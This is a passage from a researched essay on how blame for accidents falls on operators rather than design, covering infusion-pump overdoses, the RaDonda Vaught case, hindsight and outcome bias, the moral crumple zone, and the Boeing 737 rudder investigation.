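The third nurse entered 28.8 millilitres per hour, as the Edmonton nurse had. An assistant playing the second nurse asked her to confirm the rate, and she did. She also agreed that it made sense for a bag of about 130 millilitres to last four days at that rate. She was shaken when the testers told her the correct figure.

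The pump confused nurses in other ways too. Its display used "mL" for millilitres per hour and "container size" for the volume to be infused. The up-arrow button also typed the decimal point. We can't estimate from five trials with an unfamiliar pump how often nurses made this mistake at work. But an experienced nurse with no other patients waiting reproduced a fatal error, which makes carelessness a less convincing explanation for the original.

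The investigators also found reports of eight similar overdoses elsewhere, seven of them fatal. In August 2005 somebody set a different make of pump to 48 millilitres an hour instead of 2, again 24 times the intended rate. That patient survived, having received only a third of the planned dose of a second toxic drug, cisplatin. In two of the fatal cases, staff used a pump called the CADD-Legacy Plus instead of the CADD-Legacy 1. The reports were scattered across databases that few nurses would search.

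ISMP Canada asked makers to build pumps that limit the dose and display the duration, and compared such limits to the shift locks in cars. Dobish, Greenall and Hyland recount in *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* that the Alberta Cancer Board, which ran the cancer centre, released the analysis so that others could learn from it. The centre had already added a brightly coloured label with the numbers needed to program the pump. When an investigator watched two nurses set up and check an infusion, neither seemed to read the label.

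### The pain pump that started at the weakest dose

Engineers at the University of Toronto had been studying pump errors since 1992. They chose the Abbott Lifecare 4100, a pump for *patient-controlled analgesia* (PCA), which lets patients give themselves small doses of a painkiller by pressing a button. The nurse loads a cassette of the drug and enters its concentration. If the true concentration is five times the number entered, the patient gets five times the intended dose.

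This is probably how a healthy 19-year-old died after giving birth by caesarean section. Her hospital had run out of the usual morphine cassettes, which contained 1 milligram per millilitre, so a nurse loaded one containing 5. The pump was apparently still set to 1. Each dose meant to be 2 milligrams would then have been 10, and the safety limit of 30 milligrams in four hours would have allowed 150. When another nurse found the patient snoring and couldn't wake her, the pump showed that she had received 20 milligrams, but she had probably received about 100.

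Staff tested 75 of the hospital's 76 pumps of this type and found no fault that could explain the overdose. The nurse who had programmed the pump had a spotless record and had done the same task at least 50 times a year, so lack of training was an unlikely explanation. But the nurse who couldn't wake the patient took no further action, because the patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure seemed normal. One critic thought this inaction was the main lesson of the case, since an alert nurse is the last defence against a wrongly programmed pump.

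Kim Vicente, who led the Toronto research, argued in *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety* (2000) that the Abbott pump made such mistakes easy to make. He pointed out that in two of the pump's three configurations, the concentration screen started at 0.1 milligrams per millilitre, the lowest value for morphine. A nurse who accepted this value with an ordinary cassette would give ten or fifty times the intended dose. Abbott had written in 1997 that one key to using such pumps successfully was "a well-educated clinical staff". Vicente agreed that training was necessary, but said that attentive, well-trained people still make mistakes.

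### What happened when the screens changed

The Toronto group designed a new interface with fewer steps, clearer messages and a display showing where the nurse was in the sequence. In one experiment, twelve student nurses performed six programming tasks on a computer simulation of each interface. They were faster with the new one, made fewer errors and found the work less demanding. The evidence on errors was fairly weak, because it passed the usual statistical threshold only when the researchers tested for an improvement and ignored the possibility that the new design was worse.

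Vicente described a second experiment in *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety*. The participants were professional nurses, who had on average more than five years' experience with the old interface and only half an hour with the new one. A nurse could have to go through as many as 27 screens with the old design, compared with 12 with the new one. The nurses made some drug concentration errors with the old design but none with the new one.

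Vicente concluded that negligence and incompetence did not cause the errors, because "if people were to blame," a new design would have made no difference. That conclusion is too strong, because a better design can also protect patients from careless nurses, just as a shift lock protects pedestrians from careless drivers. The experiments do show that many of the errors could have been avoided without finding better nurses.

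Abbott asked another human-factors specialist to reply. Andre (2000), in *Human Factors Consultant Rebuts PCA Pump Danger Charges*, objected to a simpler remedy, making the pump show the highest concentration first. A nurse who had to scroll down could still stop at 0.5 instead of 5.0. Changing the order might even cause more errors, because nurses using the factory settings were used to rejecting the first option, 1 milligram, and accepting the second, 5 milligrams. If Abbott swapped the two, habit would lead them to choose the wrong one.

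This is a good objection to swapping the options, because habit had misled the copilot at Shannon in the same way. It is a weaker objection to redesigning the whole interface, since nurses with years of old habits made no errors entering the drug concentration in the second experiment. Andre also called preventing the error through design "an almost impossible task", because the nurse would always have to enter the right concentration. But Abbott later sold a pain pump that read a barcode on the drug container.

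### How many patients died?

In 2003 Vicente's group estimated that programming errors with the Abbott pump had killed between 65 and 667 people since 1988. They had found reports of five to eight deaths, and couldn't give an exact count because some of the reports were anonymous and might have described the same cases. Studies of hospitals suggested that staff reported between 1.2 and 7.7 per cent of harmful events. Dividing five deaths by 0.077 gives the low estimate of 65, and dividing eight by 0.012 gives the high estimate of 667.

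Abbott said that more than 22 million patients had used the pump safely, so the estimated risk of death was between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000. The calculation assumes that hospitals report deaths as rarely as they report other harm. They probably report deaths more often, which would make the true number of deaths lower. But the true number could also be higher, because most of the reports came from the United States and hospitals in many other countries used the pump. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a handful of reports could represent dozens of deaths.

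### From user error to use error

American regulators had already accepted the principle. *Do It By Design*, an FDA primer from the 1990s, told manufacturers that a device's design often helps cause errors in its use. Official documents increasingly used the neutral term "use error". An international standard followed in 2007, on making medical devices easier to use safely. Newman (2019), an engineer writing in a trade magazine, gave a strong version of the new approach, in which a use error must be treated as a defect, like a failed component.

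The turning point came in April 2010, when the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reported about 56,000 adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009. Companies carried out 87 recalls in those years, 14 of which involved a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The agency acknowledged that users had made some of the errors but attributed many of the events to poor design and engineering, which could "contribute to user error". Some pumps didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. In one case, a faulty pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, and a nurse might easily have thought she had pressed the key twice.

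More than 500 of the reports involved deaths, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). A report does not establish the cause of a death, so these counts can't show how many deaths the pumps caused. They also have to be set against the number of such pumps in the United States, which was over two million in 2006. The reports still persuaded the agency that dealing with one pump at a time wasn't working. It asked makers for more information about design and for tests in the places where people would use the pumps. The same month, Medical Device Network reported, the agency told Baxter to recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in American use, after the company had failed for years to fix serious problems.

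Makers now have to consider users' mistakes before they sell a device. FDA slides from July 2026 show a table in which a company lists each task, the mistakes a user might make, the harm that could result and how the company will control the risk. In May 2026 the agency published *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, which explains how much of this evidence to submit. In August it updated its main guidance for the first time in ten years. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, noted that the core expectations had not changed: makers should reduce risks through design as far as possible and test devices with people like those who will use them.

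Both documents are guidance, so companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The binding requirement is older and more general. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, by Hoste, Feng and Wiyor, traced it to federal rules that required a device's design to address the needs of the user and the patient.

### Smart pumps and their alarms

Many newer pumps have a safeguard that the Edmonton pump lacked. These "smart" pumps contain a library of drugs with dose limits, and they warn the nurse if a setting is outside those limits. A nurse can override a *soft limit* but not a *hard limit*. A hard limit for fluorouracil would probably have stopped the Edmonton overdose if the nurse had selected the drug from the library.

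Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues tested smart pumps with heart-surgery patients in a trial published in 2005, and found no measurable reduction in serious medication errors. Nurses had bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions. The pump made bypassing easy, so blaming the nurses alone would overlook its design. Nurses who often see warnings about harmless settings also learn to dismiss warnings, as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "proceed". Making every limit impossible to override would create a different danger, because some patients need unusual doses.

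Design problems have continued. In 2025 Baxter warned hospitals that its newer Novum IQ pump could deliver too little fluid, after reports of serious injuries and two deaths. Hospitals could keep using the pump if staff followed extra instructions, which again left nurses to make up for a fault in the machine. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, published in 2026, reported that nurses generally found a pump easy to use, but it also identified flaws in the pump's interface.

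### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

Regulators' acceptance of use error did not bind prosecutors. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerised drug cabinet. The cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam, so her search didn't find it. She used an override to search more widely and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

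The cabinet made it easy to choose the wrong drug, since typing two letters was enough to bring up a paralysing agent. Vaught said that overrides were routine at the hospital, which was having trouble with its computer systems. But she also missed several warnings unrelated to the search screen. The vial's cap identified the drug as a paralysing agent, and it was a powder that she had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes ready to inject. She then left Murphey unmonitored. The case for individual fault is stronger here than in Edmonton, where the wrong number appeared on the label.

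Vanderbilt fired Vaught and settled with Murphey's family, but did not report the error to regulators, though it should have. Federal inspectors learned of it from an anonymous tip the following autumn. Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later gave her three years' probation. Nobody prosecuted the hospital. Meanwhile, ISMP Canada's American counterpart had recommended that cabinets require at least five letters for an override search, enough to keep vecuronium out of the results when someone searched for Versed.

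## Why does blame settle on the operator first?

Experiments suggest that people judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly, which is one reason operators attract blame. The jurors who convicted RaDonda Vaught, for example, knew that her patient had died. Investigators also tend to stop looking for causes when they reach a mistake they know how to deal with, which often saves makers and employers money.

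### Knowing how it ended

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read a short account of an event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some of them also read a final sentence, often false, stating which outcome had occurred. Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

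The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats seemed much more important to students who read that the British had won than to those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, the hot pipe at Three Mile Island looks like an obvious warning to anyone who already knows that the valve was open.

Fischhoff then told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They could not fully do so. Attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and its pooled estimate of the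 effect was only 0.12. The bias probably exists, but it may be small in some settings.

The evidence is more consistent for *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when we know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

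The original experiment had only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and found outcome effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated decisions lower when the outcomes were bad.

The bias looks weaker when people judge cases closer to a real investigation. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three accounts of hospital incidents, each with an investigator's findings, and varied only what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. They chose punitive recommendations 67 times after a death and 42 times after little or no harm. Responsibility ratings differed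 more by who was judging than by outcome, with members of the public giving an average of 3.67 and patient-safety experts with a clinical background giving 2.82.

Neither bias explains why people blame the copilot instead of the engineer. In hindsight, the engineer who put two identical switches side by side should look just as foolish as the copilot who pulled the wrong one.

### Acts and circumstances

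People may blame the operator first partly because they tend to explain what others do by their character and make too little allowance for their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had not chosen their side, they thought that those who had written in favour of Castro liked him more than those who had written against him did. Writing an essay is very different from flying a plane, but somebody reading an accident report is in a similar position to those students, because the report describes what the copilot did and the reader has to imagine how the levers felt in the dark.

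*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested how people divide blame between a person and a machine. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that federal law might have to set the safety standards instead. That is a lot to infer from short stories, since real jurors hear days of expert evidence. The jury in the Bookout case blamed Toyota's electronics after hearing such evidence.

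People who learn of a design flaw do seem to take it into account. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In two of them, a hospital's AI system gave a patient with worrying symptoms a low priority, and the patient either received medication after a long wait or died. The death increased blame for the hospital more than blame for the developer or the AI system. Setting aside the other factors in the study, the outcome accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in blame for the hospital and 2 to 4 per cent for the developer and the AI system.

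Some participants also read that the system had decided on the basis of the patient's sex or race. This increased blame for the developer more than for the hospital, and hardly affected blame for the system. A worse outcome, by contrast, mainly increased blame for the organisation using the system. After a real accident, the outcome is usually obvious at once, but evidence about the design may take years to appear. The comparison with operators is imperfect, however, because these studies measured blame for an organisation that had chosen to adopt the system, not for a nurse who had to work with it.

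### Where investigators stop looking

Investigators can trace the causes of an accident back almost indefinitely. In the wartime wheels-up accidents, for example, they could go from the copilot to the look-alike levers, and from there to the accident reports that engineers never saw. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out that such a chain has no natural stopping point. In practice, he argued, people stop when they reach a familiar cause that they know how to fix. Operator error usually meets both conditions, because everyone makes mistakes and every organisation knows how to retrain somebody.

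A machine's own records can lead investigators to blame the operator and look no further. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how people enter numbers into devices, warns that a badly designed device may mishandle a correction and log the result as what the operator instructed. A nurse who notices a wrong digit and fixes it could then appear to have typed the wrong dose.

A Belgian factory shows, on a small scale, how the usual response to accidents can influence what people identify as the cause. At the time of an accident there with a pallet mover, a vehicle for shifting loads, the area was crowded, the load was outside its proper zone and production pressure was high. But according to *Improving Pallet Mover Safety in the Manufacturing Industry*, the contractor disciplined the driver, and the plant responded to such accidents mainly with personal warnings and retraining. The factory's method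 of analysis already allowed for technical and organisational causes, so a better investigation form would not have solved the problem.

Richard Holden, a human-factors researcher, examined 27 major air accidents and found that investigators had treated the pilots or crew as the main cause in 26 of them, a figure cited in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* the analysis of risks. The figure doesn't show how often investigators stopped at the crew, because an investigator can write that the pilot pulled the wrong lever and then examine the lever's design at length.

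Holloway and Johnson tested this in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*. They separately classified every cause named in 114 major NTSB reports published between 1996 and 2004, on accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles, pipelines and hazardous materials. The ranges below reflect small differences between their classifications.

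| Type of cause | Share of all causes | Share of reports naming it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individuals, including maintenance workers | 31–32% | 59–67% |
| Organisations, including regulators | 49–50% | 77–83% |
| Equipment, including its design | 16–17% | 41–46% |

Only 15 or 16 reports named individuals without naming any organisation, while 33 to 40 named organisations but no individuals. This is good evidence against the claim that investigators always stop at the operator. The air accident reports fit Holden's account more closely, since 9 of the 30 named individuals but no organisation. In a study of Canadian air accidents from 1996 to 2003, Johnson and Holloway found that investigators attributed most of the accidents to human error, and that investigators were more likely to list management and regulation as contributing factors than as primary causes.

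Holloway and Johnson counted only full reports by an independent agency, not its shorter accident briefs. Most accidents never get a full report. A police officer at the roadside or a manager at the factory has less time and expertise than the agency's investigators, and often more to lose from a wider search. Hospitals seem to resemble the factory more than the NTSB. Lea and colleagues write that most recommendations after serious incidents are weak ones aimed at staff, such as reminders, new policies and retraining.

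### What each explanation costs

Retraining a nurse might cost a hospital a few hundred dollars, but if a pump has a design defect, its maker may have to repair or replace every one it has sold. Baxter had to recall 200,000 Colleague pumps, which would cost $200 million at an assumed $1,000 each. The maker also has to admit that the hazard exists in hospitals where nobody has yet been hurt, which invites lawsuits and may damage sales.

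Retraining may not be cheaper for society as a whole, because it has to be repeated for every new operator, while a design change can protect all of them. The design change may also cost very little, as with the key head that General Motors rejected. But the party that pays for the change may not be the one that benefits from it.

The law can make blaming the user even more attractive. Under the traditional rule of *contributory negligence*, which a few American states still apply, injured people recover nothing from a negligent party if their own carelessness contributed to the injury. Most states now use *comparative negligence*, which reduces compensation in proportion to the injured person's share of the fault. Many of these states also award nothing if that share exceeds half.

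Suppose a driver suffers losses of $5 million. If a jury finds the driver 20 per cent at fault, the carmaker pays $4 million. At 50 per cent it pays $2.5 million, and at 51 per cent it may pay nothing. The carmaker therefore has good reason to hire an expert on the driver's behaviour, even if it privately accepts that the car was defective. Some courts limit the use of the driver's fault as a defence in defective-product claims, so the incentive varies from place to place.

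A patient who receives an overdose from a pump has usually done nothing careless, but in many states the pump's maker still owes less if it persuades the jury that the hospital was partly at fault. The patient's lawyers have an incentive to blame the manufacturer instead, because it can usually pay far more than a nurse. Lawsuits therefore don't always favour blaming the operator, but people who believe an accident was their own fault may never sue.

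### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone* combines several of these pressures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, whenever an operator is formally responsible for a system but has little real control over it.

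Aviation shows how such a gap between responsibility and control can develop. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying is automated, and courts have consistently upheld this. Regulators certify an autopilot on the assumption that a pilot will take over when it reaches its limits. If it disconnects as designed and the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under the certification rules, so only the pilot's failure can be recorded. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, and they lose manual skills when automation does most of the work.

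Publicity can make people quicker to blame the operator. In 1986 a newspaper quoted an aviation expert as saying that the Airbus A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". People who believe that a machine can correct any human mistake will be slow to suspect the machine after a crash.

Elish draws her main evidence from news coverage of Three Mile Island and Air France 447. Two weeks after the reactor accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A month later, the Associated Press mentioned the poor design of control rooms only near the end of a story. Reporters covering the Air France crash also focused on the pilots and left the known problem with the airspeed probes until later.

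Her counterexample is the Therac-25, which a *New York Times* headline linked to a "computer mistake". She suggests two reasons for the difference. The press learned of the overdoses only after months of investigation, so there was no early rush to find a culprit. The operators also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless a patient complained, whereas the reactor operators and the pilots knew that something was wrong and appeared to have a chance to fix it. If she is right, blame falls most heavily on operators who could see the problem but lacked the information or training to solve it.

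A few news stories can't show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish acknowledges that not every automated system produces one. She writes mainly about American attitudes to blame and doesn't analyse legal liability. The experiment by Awad and colleagues gives her idea some independent support because it compared humans and machines that made the same mistakes.

It is harder to decide when blame is misplaced. The Air France pilots were poorly prepared but also made serious mistakes. To say they took too much of the blame, we need some idea of how much they deserved, and the concept doesn't provide one. It is more useful as a reason to check who really had control than as proof that an operator was innocent.

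### Does blame make operators more careful?

Holding operators responsible can also prevent accidents. A driver who expects to lose a licence for speeding has a reason to slow down, and a nurse who expects nobody to check may skip a tedious step. Even punishing people more severely for worse outcomes can make sense. Baron and Hershey point out that it is often hard to tell what somebody knew at the time, so the severity of the harm may be a clue to how negligent they were.

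But the threat of punishment works only on choices. It can discourage a pilot from skipping a checklist, but not from pulling the wrong lever by mistake. Pilots already have a much stronger reason to avoid crashing than fear of an investigator, and even that didn't stop wartime pilots from confusing the flap and wheel controls. Punishment can also discourage the reports that would reveal a defect, as it may have done before the Air Inter crash.

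The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in 1970 that accident costs should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. A driver can avoid drink-driving more easily than a carmaker can prevent it, while an aircraft maker can fit a shaped knob more easily than thousands of pilots can stay perfectly attentive on every landing. Sometimes both sides could easily take precautions, and then it makes sense to hold both responsible, as the *Larsen* ruling allowed.

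## What brought hidden defects to light?

An operator's account alone has rarely exposed a design defect, and operators are sometimes wrong about what happened. Most of the Audi drivers who blamed their cars had pressed the wrong pedal. When makers or authorities accepted that a design was at fault, the evidence usually came from tests, pooled reports, recorded data, lawsuits, insiders, journalists, independent investigators or a second disaster.

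The table shows how long it took to recognise the defect in seven cases. Most cases involved several kinds of evidence, so the last column is a judgement about which kind mattered most.

| Case | First known harm | First acknowledgement | Delay | Decisive route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors ignition switch | July 2004 | February 2014 | 9 years 7 months | A lawsuit |
| Firestone tyres | About late 1993 | August 2000 | Nearly 7 years | Complaints pooled by a regulator |
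| Chernobyl reactor | April 1986 | November 1992 | 6 years 7 months | Independent investigators |
| Boeing 737 rudder | March 1991 | November 1996 | 5 years 8 months | A surviving crew and tests on the valve |
| Therac-25 | June 1985 | May 1986 | 11 months | Reproducing the fault |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | October 1979 | 7 months | Independent investigators |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | April 2019 | 5 months | A second crash |

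Seven cases are too few to rank the routes, and some of the dates are debatable. Chernobyl's delay would fall to 17 months if it were counted only to September 1987, when Soviet experts conceded the effect of the graphite at a conference. The two longest delays involved scattered road crashes that seemed unconnected. The rudder defect stayed hidden nearly as long, although its two crashes killed 157 people, because neither wreck revealed the cause.

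### The Boeing 737 rudder

The rudder is the hinged surface at the back of an aircraft's tail fin. Pilots move it with two pedals, pressing the left or right one to swing the nose in that direction. On 3 March 1991 a United Airlines 737 was approaching Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The NTSB investigated the crash for 21 months without finding the cause. It suspected either the aircraft's controls or a rotor, a spinning wind that forms near mountains.

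On 8 September 1994, a USAir 737 approaching Pittsburgh in clear weather flew through the wake of another airliner, rolled left and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The wake alone couldn't explain the crash, because test pilots later flew a 737 through similar wakes about 150 times without losing control. Calculations from the flight path indicated that the rudder had swung fully left. But the flight recorder stored only 13 types of data, and these did not include the positions of the rudder or the pedals, so investigators could not tell from it whether a pilot had moved the rudder.

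The Seattle Times (1996) described Boeing's pressure to blame the pilots. In 1997, Boeing suggested to the NTSB that the wake had startled the crew and that a pilot could have pressed the left rudder pedal and kept pressing. It compared this to drivers who stamp on the accelerator thinking it is the brake. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) explains that investigators rejected the comparison because a driver uses the same foot for both pedals, while a pilot uses a different foot for each, with the control column between them. Investigators also found no case of an airline pilot holding full rudder in the wrong direction until the aircraft went out of control.

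The best evidence for another explanation came from a crew who survived. On 9 June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 with 53 people on board suddenly swung and rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia. The captain said he "stood pretty hard" on the left pedal, which should have corrected the swing, and the first officer remembered him doing so. But the pedal felt stiffer than normal and the aircraft still tended to roll. They were flying at about 250 knots, fast enough for the roll controls on the wings to overcome the rudder. The USAir 737 had been flying at about 190 knots, and its roll controls soon became too weak to do so.

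Investigators were meanwhile testing the valve that directs hydraulic fluid to move the rudder. The valve has two metal slides, one inside the other, in a fixed housing. If one slide jams, the other is supposed to cancel its effect. In August and October 1996 investigators chilled the unit from the Pittsburgh wreck to about −40°F and pumped in fluid at 170°F. The outer slide briefly stuck to the housing. Boeing's engineers studied the results and found that while the slide was stuck, a hard press on a pedal could bend the linkage and push the inner slide too far. The fluid would then flow the wrong way and move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command.

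In a later demonstration on the ground, the pedal pushed an investigator's foot back however hard he pressed, and stopped almost at once when he gave up. A pilot could therefore have regained control of the rudder only by no longer pressing against the pedal, which a pilot in a rolling aircraft is very unlikely to try.

Acohido (1996), in *737 inspections ordered; Boeing admits rudder problem*, reported that airlines would have to inspect thousands of 737s within ten days. Boeing conceded that the rudder valve could jam but did not accept that a jam had caused either crash. The following year, it proposed its pilot-error explanation for the Pittsburgh crash.

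For the Eastwind flight, Boeing suggested that the captain had lightly pressed the right pedal. Computer simulations of this explanation and of a reversed rudder both matched the recorded headings to within about a degree, so the recorder data couldn't show which was correct. But Boeing's explanation could be true only if both pilots were wrong about which pedal the captain had pressed and how hard, and if he had reacted faster than he did in a later test, when he knew what was coming.

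The valve tests also supported the crew. Investigators jammed the outer slide in three units to see how far from neutral it had to be before the rudder stalled or reversed. In the more sensitive direction, the threshold was 38 per cent of the slide's travel for a new unit, 17 per cent for Eastwind's and 12 per cent for the one from Pittsburgh.

In March 1999 the NTSB concluded that reversed rudders had most likely caused all three events. The evidence is strongest for Eastwind, where the crew could describe what the pedal did. For Pittsburgh, the cockpit voice recorder picked up the first officer grunting with effort, although holding full rudder on a normally working 737 takes only about 70 pounds of force. The evidence is weakest for Colorado Springs, where the flight data recorder stored just five measurements and fire had ruined the valve. Nobody found physical traces of a jam in any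 of the valves, and the temperatures that produced a jam in the laboratory would not normally occur in flight. The FAA and the valve's maker thought this left the cause unproven.

By then Boeing had redesigned the valve. Its chief safety officer said the company had "completely eliminated any possibility of a rudder reversal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*. But in September 2000 the FAA announced a broader redesign after a panel found more than a dozen other possible failures that the earlier fixes had not addressed, the Los Angeles Times reported. Boeing (2000) called the changes "enhancements".

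### What a test can prove

To reproduce a fault, testers need to know roughly what the operator was doing and what condition the machine was in. Fritz Hager could reproduce the Therac-25 fault because his operator remembered her keystrokes. If testers get the conditions wrong, as AECL's engineers did by typing too slowly, their failure to find a fault is very weak evidence that none exists.

Even a successful test shows only that a fault can happen, and other evidence has to show that it did. The thermal test proved that the Pittsburgh valve could jam, but without the Eastwind crew's account, Boeing would have had a stronger case that it never did so in flight.

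### Why one clinic may never see a pattern

When a rare fault causes accidents in different places, each operator may see only one. Eleven Therac-25s were in use, and five overdoses occurred from June 1985 to April 1986, an average (*λ*) of 5/11 per machine. Under a Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a machine has no overdose is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup> and the chance that it has exactly one is *λe*<sup>−*λ*</sup>. These are about 63 and 29 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that a clinic with one machine would see two or more.

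Anyone who received every report would have had a second case by 26 July 1985, less than eight weeks after the first. The Tyler clinic had its second overdose in April 1986, and Hager then found the fault. If five overdoses fell at random on eleven machines, the chance of at least one machine having more than one would be about two in three. So some clinic was likely to see a repeat, but nobody could predict which one or how many patients would be hurt first. This model is too simple, because Tyler's operator made the same quick correction both times and the clinic's machine was probably at higher risk than most.

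AECL was best placed to connect the cases, but it told Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no others. The clinics eventually connected the cases themselves. Leveson and Turner report that at a meeting in March 1987, users and regulators went through all six accidents with the company and agreed on a list of changes. A Canadian regulator credited the meeting with producing a consensus in one day.

Outsiders can also pool reports if they can get them. The Seattle Times' *The 737's Rudder-Control Concerns* (1995) surveyed the service-difficulty reports that airlines had filed with the FAA. Boeing admitted the problem nearly two years later.

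### Fewer than one problem in a hundred

Hospitals rarely told regulators when a device went wrong. In November 1989 Charles Bowsher, head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, testified about a study of ten kinds of medical device. It found that the FDA had known about fewer than 1 per cent of the problems hospitals had with them.

The GAO had identified 1,176 problems in that study, published in 1986. Hospitals reported only about half of them to anyone outside the hospital, and the proportion was no higher when a patient had been injured. They made 83 per cent of these reports orally, and nearly all went to manufacturers or to intermediaries such as distributors. In 85 per cent of cases the hospital did something to prevent a recurrence. Staff who had solved the problem for their own patients may have seen little reason to report it, even though other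 hospitals still had the same device.

The figure covers problems of every kind, including worn parts, and only 37 per cent of them could have led to death or serious injury. It therefore doesn't mean that regulators missed 99 per cent of deaths.

Since late 1984 a federal rule had required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Reports to the FDA rose from about 2,500 a year to about 18,000. But according to the GAO, only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. A third of the manufacturers that inspectors checked did not know the rule existed.

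In 1990 Congress required hospitals, too, to report problems with medical devices. Manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports in 1991–94 as in the previous four years. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that the system still gave no early warning, because the FDA did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the problems promptly. A reporting system is of little use unless it has enough staff to investigate the reports.

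### Confidential reports and early warnings

American pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before adding reports to its database, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

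Pilots' reports to NASA helped in the rudder investigation. Pilots had often described being surprised by the force of another aircraft's wake, but they typically recovered easily, which made the wake a less convincing explanation for the Pittsburgh crash. The reports are less useful for calculating how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. Removing names also makes it harder to ask the pilots questions later.

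Under the early-warning system that Congress created after the Firestone recall, vehicle manufacturers send NHTSA regular counts of deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, sorted by model and type of component. A sudden rise can reveal a defect that no single garage would notice. But sorting by component can also split up the evidence of a single defect. If an ignition switch like General Motors' caused two crashes, the manufacturer might file one under airbags and the other under the engine.

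### What recorders leave out

Many cars now have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data when a crash sets off or nearly sets off the airbags. The data typically include the car's speed and whether the driver was pressing the accelerator or brake. American rules specify what a recorder must store but don't require carmakers to fit one.

A recorder can clear a driver or confirm a mistake, but only if it measures the right things and keeps working. The recorder in Candice Anderson's Saturn stored nothing after the car lost power, so the defect that cut the power could also prevent the evidence from being recorded. A recorder may also log the signal from a pedal sensor rather than the position of the driver's foot. If the sensor fails, the record can make it look as though the driver pressed the accelerator.

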